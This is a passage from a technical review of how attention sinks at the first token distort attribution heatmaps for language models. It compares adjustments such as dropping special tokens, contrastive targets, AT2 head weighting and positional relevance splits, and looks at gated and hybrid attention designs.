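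With the amount of remaining text controlled, random scores came last on both models in the test of whether the kept words preserve the output. In the reverse test, which removes high-scoring words and measures the damage, random scores still beat at least two of the eight other methods on each model. The control makes the comparison fairer, but Huang and Chan note that the perturbed inputs may still differ from natural text.

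A sink could also distort these tests. If the scored tokens include BOS and a method ranks it highly, the removal test will often set its vector to zero. The damage from weakening the sink would then count as evidence that the method had found important text. Huang and Chan offer two versions of their tests, one that recomputes attention after the change and one that keeps the attention weights from the original run. If removing BOS did much more damage with recomputed attention than with the original weights, that would suggest the model needed BOS mainly to absorb attention. Leaving BOS and the template tokens untouched in every condition would avoid the problem.

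### Repeated information

None of these improvements solves the problem of redundancy, because whether distant text matters can depend on whether later text repeats it. Sun and colleagues removed distant copies of the words that the Routing Transformer was about to predict. This had almost no effect when the same words also occurred within the last 2,000 tokens, but made predictions worse when they didn't.

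Removing passages in random groups can detect some of this reliance. Suppose an answer survives if at least one of two copies remains, and the analyst removes each copy independently with probability $q$. Copy A makes a difference only when copy B is missing, so the average effect of keeping A is

$$P(\text{answer}\mid A\text{ kept})-P(\text{answer}\mid A\text{ removed})=1-(1-q)=q.$$

Removing half the passages gives each copy a score of 0.5, and removing a tenth gives each 0.1. Removing one copy at a time gives both copies zero. The score depends on the removal rate as well as on the model, so an analyst should report the rate.

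Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attribution scores in two ways, both by removing several sources at once. The first removes the $k$ highest-scoring sources and measures how much the response's log-probability drops. This reveals a pair of copies only if both are among the top $k$. The second removes random sets of sources and measures the rank correlation between the sum of the remaining scores and the response's probability. A sum can't represent the rule "either copy is enough", because it counts the second copy as much as the first.

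Changing a fact in one place can also fail to reveal semantic reliance if the input repeats that fact elsewhere. If a schedule on page 14 of the contract repeats the 30-day notice period, changing the period only on page one creates a contradiction, and the model may still answer "30". The analyst has to change every statement of the notice period, including indirect ones such as a start date and an end date 30 days apart.

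## Adjusting attribution scores for sinks

Changing the prompt and rerunning the model is the better test of whether it relies on a token, but an analyst first has to choose which of several thousand tokens to change. A heatmap that shows little besides the sink doesn't help them choose, so analysts adjust the scores. Some adjustments only hide the sink's relevance, while others move it to different tokens or change what the scores explain.

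### Leaving out special tokens

The most common adjustment is to compute the scores as usual, drop the special tokens and rescale the rest, as Tan and colleagues do. Dropping BOS loses no information about the prompt's content, because BOS can't hold any, but the reader no longer sees how much relevance BOS had.

That amount matters for comparisons, such as when an analyst runs the same agent prompt through two models, drops the special tokens and rescales the remaining scores to add up to 100%.

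| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance on the dropped tokens | 20% | 90% |
| Tool descriptions before rescaling | 8% | 2% |
| Tool descriptions after rescaling | 10% | 20% |

If the dropped tokens had a share $p$, rescaling multiplies every other share by $1/(1-p)$, which is 1.25 for model A and 10 for model B. The tool descriptions' share is therefore four times as large in model A as in model B before rescaling, but half as large afterwards. At $p=0.99$, rescaling multiplies the remaining scores by 100, including any small errors in them.

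Negative scores can make rescaling to a fixed total useless. If BOS has 1.9 of a total relevance of 2.0 and the two other tokens have 1.6 and −1.5, those two add up to 0.1, and dividing by 0.1 turns them into 16 and −15. Dividing by the largest score, as Tan and colleagues do, avoids this but makes the whole scale depend on one token. They use normalised scores to compare the relevance of a prompt's instructions across models of different sizes. The instructions had no negative relevance in the 0.6-billion-parameter model but clearly negative relevance in the larger models, which means that they favoured the correct token there. Rescaling can't change a sign, so it doesn't affect that finding. The size of the shift is less certain, because the strongest token may differ from model to model.

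Arora and colleagues drop BOS for a different reason, which is that it can make neurons that respond to different tokens look alike. They group neurons that respond to the same input tokens, using the cosine similarity of the neurons' lists of scores. Suppose one neuron has scores of 0.9 on BOS and 0.1 on "Dallas", and another has 0.9 on BOS and 0.1 on "capital". Their similarity is 0.99 with BOS and zero without it. But cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the scores, so once BOS is dropped, a neuron with 1% of its relevance on content counts the same as one with 99%.

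In another experiment, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Leaving out BOS made this conclusion more conservative, because BOS would usually have counted as a distant token and made neurons in later layers look even less local.

Analysts can also hold special tokens fixed while computing the scores, which can give a different ranking of the content tokens than dropping the special tokens afterwards. Suppose the target is $F=bc_1+c_2$, where $b=1$ represents BOS and $c_1=4$ and $c_2=3$ represent two content tokens. The first content token has an effect only if BOS is present. With a reference of zero for all three, integrated gradients gives 2 to BOS, 2 to the first content token and 3 to the second. If BOS is then dropped, the second content token still scores higher than the first. If BOS instead stays at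 1 in the reference, the first gets 4 and the second 3. Holding BOS fixed measures the content's effect in a model with a working sink, which is usually what an analyst wants to know.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* takes this approach and publishes its list of skipped tokens. The study compares the attribution scores for a model's answer with those for its explanation of the answer, to check whether both draw on the same input tokens. For Llama models, the list contains BOS, the markers before and after the speaker's role, the marker that ends a turn, the newline and an arrow token. The method never perturbs these tokens and leaves them out of the comparison.

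It is hard to tell exactly which tokens the study excluded, even with the published list. The main text gives punctuation as an example of skipped tokens, but according to a note beside the list, the main experiments kept it. The Llama 3 vocabulary also has single tokens for a double newline and for a full stop followed by a newline, and neither is on the list.

Skipping every newline is riskier than skipping BOS, because some newlines store the preceding text and others mark position. In the invented contract example, the newline after the termination clause had 6% of the relevance and the clause itself had 4%. If the newline stored the clause, dropping all newlines would hide more than half of the evidence that the clause mattered. It would also hide the tokens from which Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters. It is safer to drop only the tokens in the template's fixed opening, whose states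 are the same in every prompt, and to show newlines in the body text separately.

There is little evidence that dropping special tokens makes the remaining scores more accurate, because these studies don't compare the same ranking with and without them. Dropping them also doesn't make attribution methods agree. With the same tokens skipped, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* used two methods to score Llama-3.1-8B's answers to common-sense questions and its explanations. The average rank correlation between the scores for the answer and those for the explanation was 0.18 with LIME, which removes random groups of tokens and fits a linear model to the effects, and 0.42 with a version of integrated gradients.

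### Explaining the difference between two outputs

The sink's relevance can also shrink before anyone drops a token, if the analyst explains why the model preferred one output to another. Gradient times input is linear in the target, so the scores for a difference are the differences between the scores:

$$R_i(F_a-F_b)=R_i(F_a)-R_i(F_b).$$

The same holds for AttnLRP, which analysts can compute as gradient times input with altered rules for the backward pass. A token's relevance therefore cancels if it is equal for both outputs. In this invented example, the model gives the wrong token a logit of 12 and the right one 10.

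| Source of relevance | Wrong token | Right token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Everything else | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 2 |

The first token's share falls from 58% of the wrong token's logit to 25% of the difference, and the instruction turns out to favour the right token. But a contrast doesn't always reduce the sink's share. If the first token had given the right token only 5.5 and everything else had given it 2.5, the first token would account for 1.5 of the difference, or 75%. A constant contribution that favours one candidate doesn't fully cancel in the subtraction, and what remains can make up most of a small difference.

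A contrast between two candidates hides the influences they share. If an agent calls a tool named "delete_event" when the correct name is "cancel_event", contrasting the two can help explain the choice of name. It does little to explain why the agent decided to remove an event at all, because the passages behind that decision made both names more likely. To explain that decision, an engineer has to contrast "delete_event" with a different alternative, such as the first word of a reply to the user.

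In the study by Tan and colleagues, the BOS token clearly still received relevance when the targets were contrastive. They don't report the same first-position figures for a single logit, so we can't tell how much relevance the contrast removed.

The result might also depend on the chosen alternative, so Tan and colleagues tried three other pairs of tokens in each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens with the highest positive scores stayed the same. This is reassuring about the main content tokens, but a quarter of the top ten depended on the choice.

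### Subtracting the scores for a neutral query

In a prompt with long system instructions, the analyst can keep the instructions and change the question. If a passage scores highly whatever the user asks, its high score says little about any particular answer. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* tests this idea on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each containing a different instruction. The study averages hidden states over each paragraph, describes each average by a limited number of learned features, and traces the response back to those features. For each paragraph $k$, it then computes

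$$\Delta_k=\text{share}_k(\text{question})-\text{share}_k(\text{neutral query}),$$

where the share is the paragraph's fraction of all relevance on the system prompt. The neutral query asks for "a few sentences expressing what you want to say to the reader". The table gives five of the eight questions, each of which targets one paragraph.

| Question | Target paragraph | Share with neutral query | Change in percentage points |
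|---|---|---|---|
| What is the model's name? | Identity (the first paragraph) | 20.2% | +1.8 |
| A user feels hopeless | Crisis hotline | 6.2% | +1.0 |
| 347 times 28 | Show each step in mathematics | 6.2% | +0.8 |
| A carbonara recipe | Decline cooking questions | 9.1% | +0.5 |
| Fish near coral reefs | Marine biology | 13.8% | +0.3 |

An even split across the 12 paragraphs would give each one 8.3%. The first paragraph gets more than twice that, even with the neutral query. The target paragraph for the multiplication question gets only 7.0%, so it would not stand out as important in the raw shares. The subtraction removes the large constant differences between paragraphs and leaves a small increase for the target.

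The target's share rose for all eight questions. If rises and falls were equally likely, that would happen once in 256 times. It also rose for all eight with two other ways of computing the features, but these used the same model and prompts, so they add less evidence than independent tests would. The increases were small, from 0.3 to 1.9 points across all three versions. The study reports the change only for the target paragraph, so another paragraph's share could have risen more. It used only one neutral query, so it doesn't show how much the shares vary from one irrelevant question to the next.

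The first paragraph's large share may come partly from its position next to the opening of the template. A simpler explanation is that this paragraph gives the model a name and a maker, and a model given a query that lets it say anything might well introduce itself. The neutral query may therefore not be neutral for that paragraph. Using several neutral queries on different subjects would reduce this problem.

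Subtraction also hides instructions that apply to every question. One paragraph contains an instruction to use a formal, academic tone, which should affect the neutral response as much as any other. The paragraph's $\Delta$ could be near zero even though the model relies on it every time, and none of the eight questions targets it. BOS relevance may not cancel completely, because later tokens can attend to BOS differently under the two queries even though its state is the same.

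### Learning which attention heads to trust

When Cohen-Wang and colleagues weight attention heads by removal experiments, they deal with sinks indirectly. Their method, AT2, gives each head $h$ one coefficient $\theta_h$ and scores a source $s$ by

$$\tau_s=\sum_h\theta_h\,a_h(s),$$

where $a_h(s)$ is the attention that the head pays to all the tokens in the source, averaged over the tokens of the response. To learn the coefficients, they take 2,000 training examples and mask a random half of the sources in each one, 32 times. They then choose the coefficients whose scores best predict the resulting changes in the response's probability. This costs about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once.

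Suppose one head gives a newline 0.50 of its attention and a relevant fact 0.10, while another gives the newline 0.02 and the fact 0.60. A plain average gives the newline 0.26 and the fact 0.35, which are similar scores. If training shows that the first head predicts little, its coefficient might be 0.1 and the second head's 0.9. The newline then scores 0.07 and the fact 0.55. The method needs no list of special tokens, because it reduces the influence of heads whose attention doesn't predict the effect of removing sources.

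AT2's single coefficient per head can't account for a head that switches roles, such as the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B. It gives the head's attention the same weight whether the head attends to an apostrophe or to the sink. AT2 also uses only the response's direct attention to each source. If the model has stored information from a clause at a newline, the response may attend to the newline and hardly at all to the clause. The clause could then get a low score even though masking it would change the answer.

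The evidence for AT2 is stronger than for the other adjustments, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared its scores with the effects of removing parts of the input, on examples not used for training. AT2 beat average attention and gradients on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on the reasoning steps of a DeepSeek model. It did about as well as fitting a new model to predict the effects of removals for each example, which takes at least 32 runs of the language model. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as ones trained for the task. Once trained, AT2 took less than half the time of a single run of the language model.

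Average attention did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini. For one question about field goals in a football match, it gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 picked out tokens related to the answer. In the tests on supplied documents, the sources covered only the documents, not BOS or the template, so those results show that AT2 copes with misleading attention inside a text but not how it would score the first token of the whole prompt.

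### Scoring sentences and passages

Scoring whole sentences removes newlines and full stops from a heatmap, but the analyst still has to account for their relevance. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, split the text at newlines and then into sentences. They assign each token to the sentence that contains it and average the scores over the tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead sum the attention over a source's tokens.

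The choice between adding and averaging token scores has a large effect on the score of a passage that includes a sink. Suppose a five-token heading and a fifty-token sentence both end in a newline with a score of 0.50, and every other token scores 0.01.

| | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | 0.54 | 0.108 |
| Sentence | 0.99 | 0.020 |
| The same sentence without its newline | 0.49 | 0.010 |

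Averaging makes the heading look five times as important as the sentence, while adding makes the sentence look nearly twice as important as the heading. In both cases, the newline doubles the sentence's score. If the newline stored the sentence, the extra relevance is correctly assigned to the sentence. If the newline was a sink or marked position, the extra relevance is false evidence that the sentence's content mattered, and the reader can no longer see that it came from the newline.

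The score of a newline between two passages should be added to the first passage, because a newline can store information only from the tokens before it. BOS should have a separate entry. Otherwise its relevance is added to the opening sentence, which may be the system instruction that the analyst most wants to assess.

Walker and Ewetz also show a way to pass relevance on instead of dropping it. When a model reasons in several steps, most methods that explain the final answer discard the relevance on earlier generated sentences. Suppose the answer has 30% of its relevance on prompt sentence 1 and 70% on a reasoning step, and the step has 10% of its own relevance on sentence 1 and 90% on prompt sentence 2. Dropping the step leaves sentence 1 with all the relevance. Passing the step's 70% back to the two sentences leaves sentence 1 with $0.30+0.70\times0.10=37\%$ and sentence 2 with 63%.

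To keep this process stable, Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero and rescale each generated sentence's scores to add up to 1. They compared the process with dropping the generated sentences, using five attribution methods, four models and three sets of questions. In tests that deleted the highest-scoring sentences and tracked the original output's probability, passing relevance on gave better results every time.

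The rescaling itself has weaker support than they suggest. They say that removing it consistently makes the results worse. On Qwen3-8B, removing it did raise the area under the probability curve from 0.186 to 0.212 (lower is better) with a score based on removing sentences. But with a score that combines attention and integrated gradients, the area fell slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346.

An analyst could treat a newline in the same way, by passing its relevance back to the words it gathered information from. LRP already does part of this as relevance moves down through the layers. Walker and Ewetz don't test this use or compare sentence scores with token scores, so their experiments are only indirect evidence that scoring passages solves the sink problem.

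### Giving position its own share

Bakish and colleagues split relevance between a token's content and its position. They use "sink" in a sense unrelated to attention sinks, to mean a place in the input that absorbs the relevance belonging to position. Their method has a separate sink for each layer.

Their proportional split for learned position vectors also works for fixed ones made of sine and cosine values. Rotary encoding has no position vector, so the method assigns relevance to the rotation of the query and the key. If $\tilde q_i$ and $\tilde k_i$ are the rotated query and key at position $i$ in one layer, the rotation receives

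$$R(\text{rotation}_i)=\tfrac12R(\tilde q_i)+\tfrac12R(\tilde k_i).$$

The rest of the relevance continues toward the token's content under the AttnLRP rules.

The rotary rule gives half of a key's relevance to its rotation, even when the rotation leaves the key unchanged. This is normally the case for the first token, because its position index is 0 and every rotation angle there is zero. Distance still affects the match, because the later token's query has been rotated, but the first token may attract attention mostly for other reasons. When Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key a random position, the sink in Llama-3.2-3B hardly changed. A large positional share on the first token could therefore come from an attention sink that barely depends on the rotation.

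The final score keeps only positive contributions, so a token whose effects cancel can rank above one with a nonzero net effect. For example, a token with contributions of 5 and −5 has a total of 0 and one with 2 and 1 has a total of 3, but their positive sums are 5 and 3. The scores also no longer add up to the output, and with a contrastive target they omit the negative relevance that supports the other candidate. AttnLRP can give a sink negative relevance through its key, and keeping only positive contributions would remove it.

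Bakish and colleagues tested the scores by changing the input in order of relevance and measuring how the output changed. The table shows results from one version of the test. The first two models were fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and the last was not fine-tuned.

| Model and measure | AttnLRP | Position only | Content and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, activation (higher is better) | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
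| Llama-2-7B, squared error (lower is better) | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| TinyLlama, activation | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 |
| TinyLlama, squared error | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, multiple choice, activation | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3-8B, next token, activation | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

The combined score beats AttnLRP in every row, though the gain for next-token prediction is tiny. Bakish and colleagues say their approach lowers TinyLlama's error by 51%, but that figure matches the reduction from the position-only scores. The combined score lowers the error by 39%, and in the other version of the test it does slightly worse than AttnLRP (4.08 against 4.03).

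The position-only scores do almost as well as AttnLRP, which Bakish and colleagues take as a sign of how much relevance earlier methods missed. But these scores consist of relevance that reached the queries and keys, so they may work because they show which tokens matched, whether or not position caused the match. Adding only positive parts matters a great deal, since dropping this step in an ablation on Llama-2-7B lowered the activation measure from 0.796 to 0.759, below plain AttnLRP.

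On image classifiers, the method was better than AttnLRP at finding patches that the model did not need, but it did worse in three of six comparisons when the test removed the most relevant patches first. Removing the most relevant parts first is the more important test for a long prompt, because an engineer wants to know which few passages most influenced the output.

### The masking test

Tan and colleagues also tried CP-LRP in their masking test on 60 failures and measured how much of the relevance fell on the ten strongest content tokens. The masking stops once the wrong token is no longer the model's top choice.

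| Method | Tokens masked on average | Failures in which the choice changed | Relevance on the top ten content tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% | 52% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% | 51% |
| Gradients | 3.7 | 96.7% | 44% |

CP-LRP did nearly as well as AttnLRP, even though it passes no relevance through queries and keys. In these cases, the relevance that AttnLRP passes through them, which is the hardest part to interpret for a sink, added little. The methods differed more visibly in one case where the user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas and the model wrote a comma. Gradients were strongest on words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both LRP methods highlighted the ban on commas.

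The test shows that the top scores often fall on tokens that affect the choice, but not that the model would then give the right answer, since any other top choice counted as a success. It also lacks a comparison with masking random tokens, which would show how easily these choices change. Tan and colleagues don't say whether the ranking for this test included special tokens. If it did, masking the first token might have changed some outputs by disabling the sink. Otherwise, the test provides no evidence about the relevance they greyed out.

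### What to disclose with a heatmap

A reader can undo most of these adjustments if the analyst reports a few numbers. The most important is the share of relevance on the excluded tokens, given separately for the first token, the other template tokens and the newlines in the body of the text. Where scores can be negative, the analyst should compute this share from absolute values and also give the sign of the first token's score. The analyst should also state whether they held the excluded tokens fixed during the computation or removed them from the results afterwards.

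The caption should also state the scale as a number. "Full colour means 0.8% of all relevance" is much more informative than a colour bar from 0 to 1. A comparison of two models should use the same raw scale for both, even if one heatmap then looks pale. If the analyst contrasted two outputs or subtracted a neutral query, the caption should give the alternative output or the neutral query.

The full template determines which token comes first and how many constant tokens surround the text. In the travel-plan example, a 34-word request is surrounded by about a dozen template tokens, including an empty block where the model's reasoning would otherwise go. When Tan and colleagues let the model reason before answering in 21 such failures, the pair of tokens to explain changed in four cases, and in another the model never finished generating. Two heatmaps of the same request can therefore explain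 different errors because of a template setting that neither heatmap shows.

For the calendar agent, a useful caption with invented numbers might read: "Qwen3-4B, default template with reasoning on. Wrong tool name against correct one. Not shown: first token 31% of absolute relevance (positive), other template tokens 6%, newlines 9%. Full colour is 0.8%." An engineer could see from this that the hidden tokens have almost half of the absolute relevance and that the tool descriptions are still worth testing.

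## Explanations of models designed to reduce sinks

Analysts would need fewer of these adjustments if models gave the first token little attention. Ran-Milo trained a one-layer model with ReLU attention on the trigger task, a toy setting, and it gave BOS almost no attention while being about as accurate as a softmax model.

Developers of large models have mostly kept softmax and added another way for attention heads to contribute nothing to the output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) classifies open models by their design, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* adds MiMo-V2-Flash to the list.

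| Design | Models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax attention | Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2, Qwen3 |
| Learned term in the softmax denominator | gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash |
| Gate on the attention output | Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 |

The Qwen3 models that Tan and colleagues studied therefore still have ordinary sinks, as do the Llama models used in most of the experiments on relevance. No study appears to have measured the first token's share of relevance in a model with either of the newer designs, so for now the designs' effects on explanations can only be inferred from the formulas.

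### A gate on the attention output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output $y_i$ by a gate:

$$\tilde y_i=\sigma(x_iW_g)\odot y_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalised hidden state at position $i$, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ is coordinate-wise multiplication. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps every gate value between 0 and 1. When a head has no useful output, gate values near 0 can suppress that output, whatever the head's attention weights are.

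They trained 15-billion-parameter models on 400 billion tokens with different kinds of gate. The last column averages the largest activation over the layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate value for each coordinate | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 |
| One value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Same gate for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 |
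| Gate on the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Learned constant, the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 |
| Gate that can't go below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 |

In layer 21, the most effective gate cut attention to the first token from 83% to 4%. A gate on the value vectors lowered massive activations by 88% but left much of the sink in place, which is further evidence that a sink doesn't need massive activations. This gate depends on the token that a head reads, not on the position that reads it, so the head still can't switch off at one position and stay on at another.

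### Gradients and shared directions in gated heads

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, show that a gate also weakens the gradient sink, even if the attention weights stay the same. If $\Gamma_i$ is the diagonal matrix of gate values at position $i$ and $\tilde g_i$ is the gradient at the gated output, the gradient on the first token's value vector is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial v_1}=\sum_i\alpha_{i1}\,\Gamma_i\,\tilde g_i.$$

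In the example of 1,000 positions whose aligned gradients add up to a length of 800, gate values of 0.1 would reduce that length to 80.

They tested this by keeping a gated model's attention weights and incoming gradients fixed and recomputing the first token's value gradient without the gate. The real gradient was far smaller than the recomputed one in every layer. They also trained models with the Pythia-410M architecture, with and without gates. The gate lowered average attention to the first token from 8.4% to 1.3%, and the gradient on that token's value vector from 25.4 to 5.7 times the average for other tokens. The gradient sink therefore shrank but did not disappear. These are gradients of the training loss, which may differ from gradients of a single output.

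Even this reduction may not carry over to the first token's hidden state. The largest activation in the Pythia models fell from 320 to 67, and the gradient ratio fell by about the same factor. Normalisation passes more gradient to a smaller hidden state, so the two changes could roughly cancel.

Kim and colleagues also examined the sink's effect on head outputs. When many positions copy the same value vector, their outputs share a component. If the outputs form a matrix with one row per position, this component appears as a single direction with more variance than random noise would produce, which they call a spectral spike. Let $a^2$ be its strength, $u$ the direction of the shared vector and $s_i$ the size of the component at position $i$, scaled so that the squares sum to 1. The gate reduces the strength to

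$$a^2\sum_i s_i^2\,\lVert\Gamma_iu\rVert^2.$$

The sum can't exceed 1, and it is small when the gates are nearly closed at the positions that copy the sink.

In a gated 1-billion-parameter Qwen model, directions closely aligned with the sink kept 4.7% of their raw strength and other directions kept 4.4%, so the gate shrank both almost equally. It was selective only after Kim and colleagues rescaled every coordinate to the same variance. The sink-aligned directions then kept 74% and the others 94.5%. This matters for heatmaps, which usually show shares. If a gate cuts the sink's contribution and everything else by the same factor, the sink's share of the head's output stays the same.

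### What a gate does to a heatmap

Attention maps may be more misleading in a gated model because they leave out the gate. An inactive head usually attends to the sink in an ordinary model, but in a gated model it can attend to any token, including a content token.

| | Attention to a payment clause | Attention to a tool description | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Head B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

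Averaged over the heads, the payment clause gets 0.45 of the attention and the tool description 0.15. But the clause adds a vector of relative length $0.9\times0.02=0.018$, while the tool description adds one of length $0.3\times0.8=0.24$, which is about 13 times as long. Attention can overstate the first token's contribution in the same way when its attention weight stays high and the gate is nearly closed. Multiplying attention by the length of the value vector doesn't correct this error unless the analyst also multiplies by the gate.

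Gradient methods and LRP include the gate because they work backward through it, but LRP needs a rule to divide relevance between the gate and the attention output. AttnLRP's rule for products would give each of them half. The gate's half then goes to the hidden state at the current position, from which the gate is computed. Suppose each layer of an ungated model moves 3% of the remaining relevance to the first token. With a gate added, the rule would halve this to 1.5% even if the gate were fully open, and over 28 layers the first token would accumulate 35% of the relevance instead of 57%. An analyst comparing an ordinary model with a gated one could mistake this effect of the rule for a weaker sink.

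Gradients can also fail to show why a gate is closed. At a gate value of 0.02, the sigmoid's slope is about 0.02. If an instruction in the prompt closed the head's gate, the instruction would receive little gradient through the gate, even though removing it might open the gate and change the answer.

The sinks that remain in a gated model may also have a different role. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sink in vision transformers: those that let a head do nothing and those that broadcast a shared vector to many positions. Gating eliminated the detected do-nothing sinks but increased those that looked like broadcasting sinks. If language models behave similarly, relevance on a remaining sink in the body of a prompt is worth examining more closely, because that token could be passing on content, whereas BOS could still broadcast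 only a constant.

### A learned term in the softmax denominator

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have no output gate of this kind. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned bias in the softmax denominator that lets it "pay no attention to any tokens". With $s_{ij}$ as the query–key score and $b$ as the head's learned number, the attention weight is

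$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b)+\sum_{n\le i}\exp(s_{in})}.$$

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses the same formula and describes the learned term as a virtual key that absorbs attention but adds nothing to the output. With token scores of 2, 1 and 0 and $b=3$, the tokens get weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the learned term gets 0.64. The model discards that 0.64 without rescaling the other weights, as *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, so the token weights sum to only 0.36.

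Fu and colleagues point out that this works like a gate. If $\alpha_{ib}$ is the learned term's share and $\tilde\alpha_{ij}$ are the token weights rescaled to sum to 1, the head's output is

$$y_i=(1-\alpha_{ib})\sum_{j\le i}\tilde\alpha_{ij}v_j.$$

An ordinary sink with a value vector near zero has the same effect. Fu and colleagues report that setting the first token's value vector to zero in ordinary models barely reduces performance. This conflicts with the steady rise in perplexity that Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured in Llama-3.1-8B, so the two may be only approximately equivalent.

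An analyst using attention scores has to decide how to treat the learned term's share. Suppose one head assigns 0.95 to the learned term, 0.04 to a newline and 0.01 to a tool description, and another assigns the same three 0.20, 0.08 and 0.72. The table shows the average over both heads.

| Treatment of the learned term | Newline | Tool description | No token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show its share separately | 6% | 36.5% | 57.5% |
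| Rescale the token weights in each head to sum to 1 | 45% | 55% | – |

Rescaling makes the newline almost as bright as the tool description because it treats a head that is nearly off as if it were fully active. A separate entry for "no token" avoids this. Attention rollout needs the same care. If tokens get 40% of the attention in every layer and rollout counts attention and the residual connection equally, each layer keeps 70% of the score. After the 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b, about 0.02% of the original score would remain on tokens.

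In LRP, the softmax rule assigns relevance to the learned term as well. The term has no value vector, so its attention weight has no relevance of its own, and the rule gives

$$R(b)=-\,b\,\alpha_{ib}\sum_{n\le i}R(\alpha_{in}).$$

With $b=2$, $\alpha_{ib}=0.9$ and a total relevance of 1 on the token weights, the learned term receives a relevance of −1.8, which belongs to no input token. A heatmap that omits it may look cleaner than one for an ordinary model, even if both models rely on a constant to the same extent. The relevance still depends on the overall level of the scores, as with ordinary softmax.

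Masking the first token should do less damage in gpt-oss than in an ordinary model, because the learned term can take up much of the freed attention. To test whether the model depends on sinks, an engineer would have to mask the first token and disable the learned term.

### Measuring sinks in gpt-oss

The learned term doesn't seem to eliminate the first-token sink in gpt-oss. Fu and colleagues find no sink in models of this type, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports one in gpt-oss-20b that rises and falls from layer to layer. It proposes that the learned term can't supply a constant contribution because it has no value vector, so the model still uses massive activations at BOS to supply one. If this hypothesis is correct, BOS could still receive relevance for acting as a constant.

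The usual sink measures need changing for these models. Layers in gpt-oss alternate between full attention and a window of 128 tokens, so at the end of a 12,374-token prompt, a windowed layer can't attend to the first token. Yang and Song (2026) therefore argue in *Before Attention Sinks Form* that zero attention in such a layer doesn't mean the sink has disappeared, and they measure sinks only in full-attention layers. If those layers gave the first token 40% of their attention and the windowed layers gave it none, the average over all layers would be 20%.

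They then edited the hidden states after layer 10 of gpt-oss and measured attention to the first token in layers 11, 13 and 15. This attention was higher with the edit than with the opposite edit in all 30 test prompts, by 0.056 on average. The result was only just outside the range for random edits of the same size, but it fits the view that gpt-oss still has a sink in its full-attention layers.

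### Hybrids with linear layers

Hybrid models go further and replace most softmax layers with linear ones. A linear layer stores earlier tokens in a matrix of fixed size, $S_t$, which it updates at every token. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, use the form

$$S_t=\mathrm{Diag}(a_t)\,S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top,\qquad o_t=(S_t^\top q_t)\odot g_t.$$

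The numbers in $a_t$ make old content fade, $k_tv_t^\top$ adds the new token, and $g_t$ is an output gate. Nothing forces the layer to distribute a fixed amount of attention, so it has no surplus to put on a sink. It also has no attention weights to plot, but expanding the formula gives the weight with which token $j$ contributes at position $t$ before the gate:

$$w_{tj}=\sum_c q_{t,c}\,k_{j,c}\prod_{n=j+1}^{t}a_{n,c}.$$

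These weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1. If a coordinate is multiplied by 0.999 at each token, a token's contribution through it falls to 37% of its original size after 1,000 tokens and to about four millionths after 12,373. Very little relevance could then reach the first token of a long prompt directly through that coordinate. But the factor depends on the input, and one closer to 1 would preserve much more of the contribution.

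Kimi K3, whose developers advertise a context of one million tokens, has 69 linear layers and 24 gated softmax layers. If each softmax layer moved 3% of the remaining relevance to the first token and the linear layers moved none, the first token would accumulate 52% of the total. If all 93 layers moved 3%, it would accumulate 94%. Using fewer softmax layers should therefore reduce the build-up, but it doesn't prevent it. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* also finds that sink-related activations persist in the hybrid models Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H.

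In Qwen3.6-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention, and a sink appears in some of these layers but not others. Yang and Song counted a layer as having a sink if at least half of its heads gave the first position more than 30% of their attention on average. With 256-token inputs, 11 of 50 prompts had a sink at layer 15, none at layer 19, 11 at layer 47 and none at layer 51. An average over layers or a heatmap of input tokens would hide this pattern. A layer-by-layer relevance map could show whether relevance moves to the first token mainly in the layers with a sink.

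### Contexts of a million tokens

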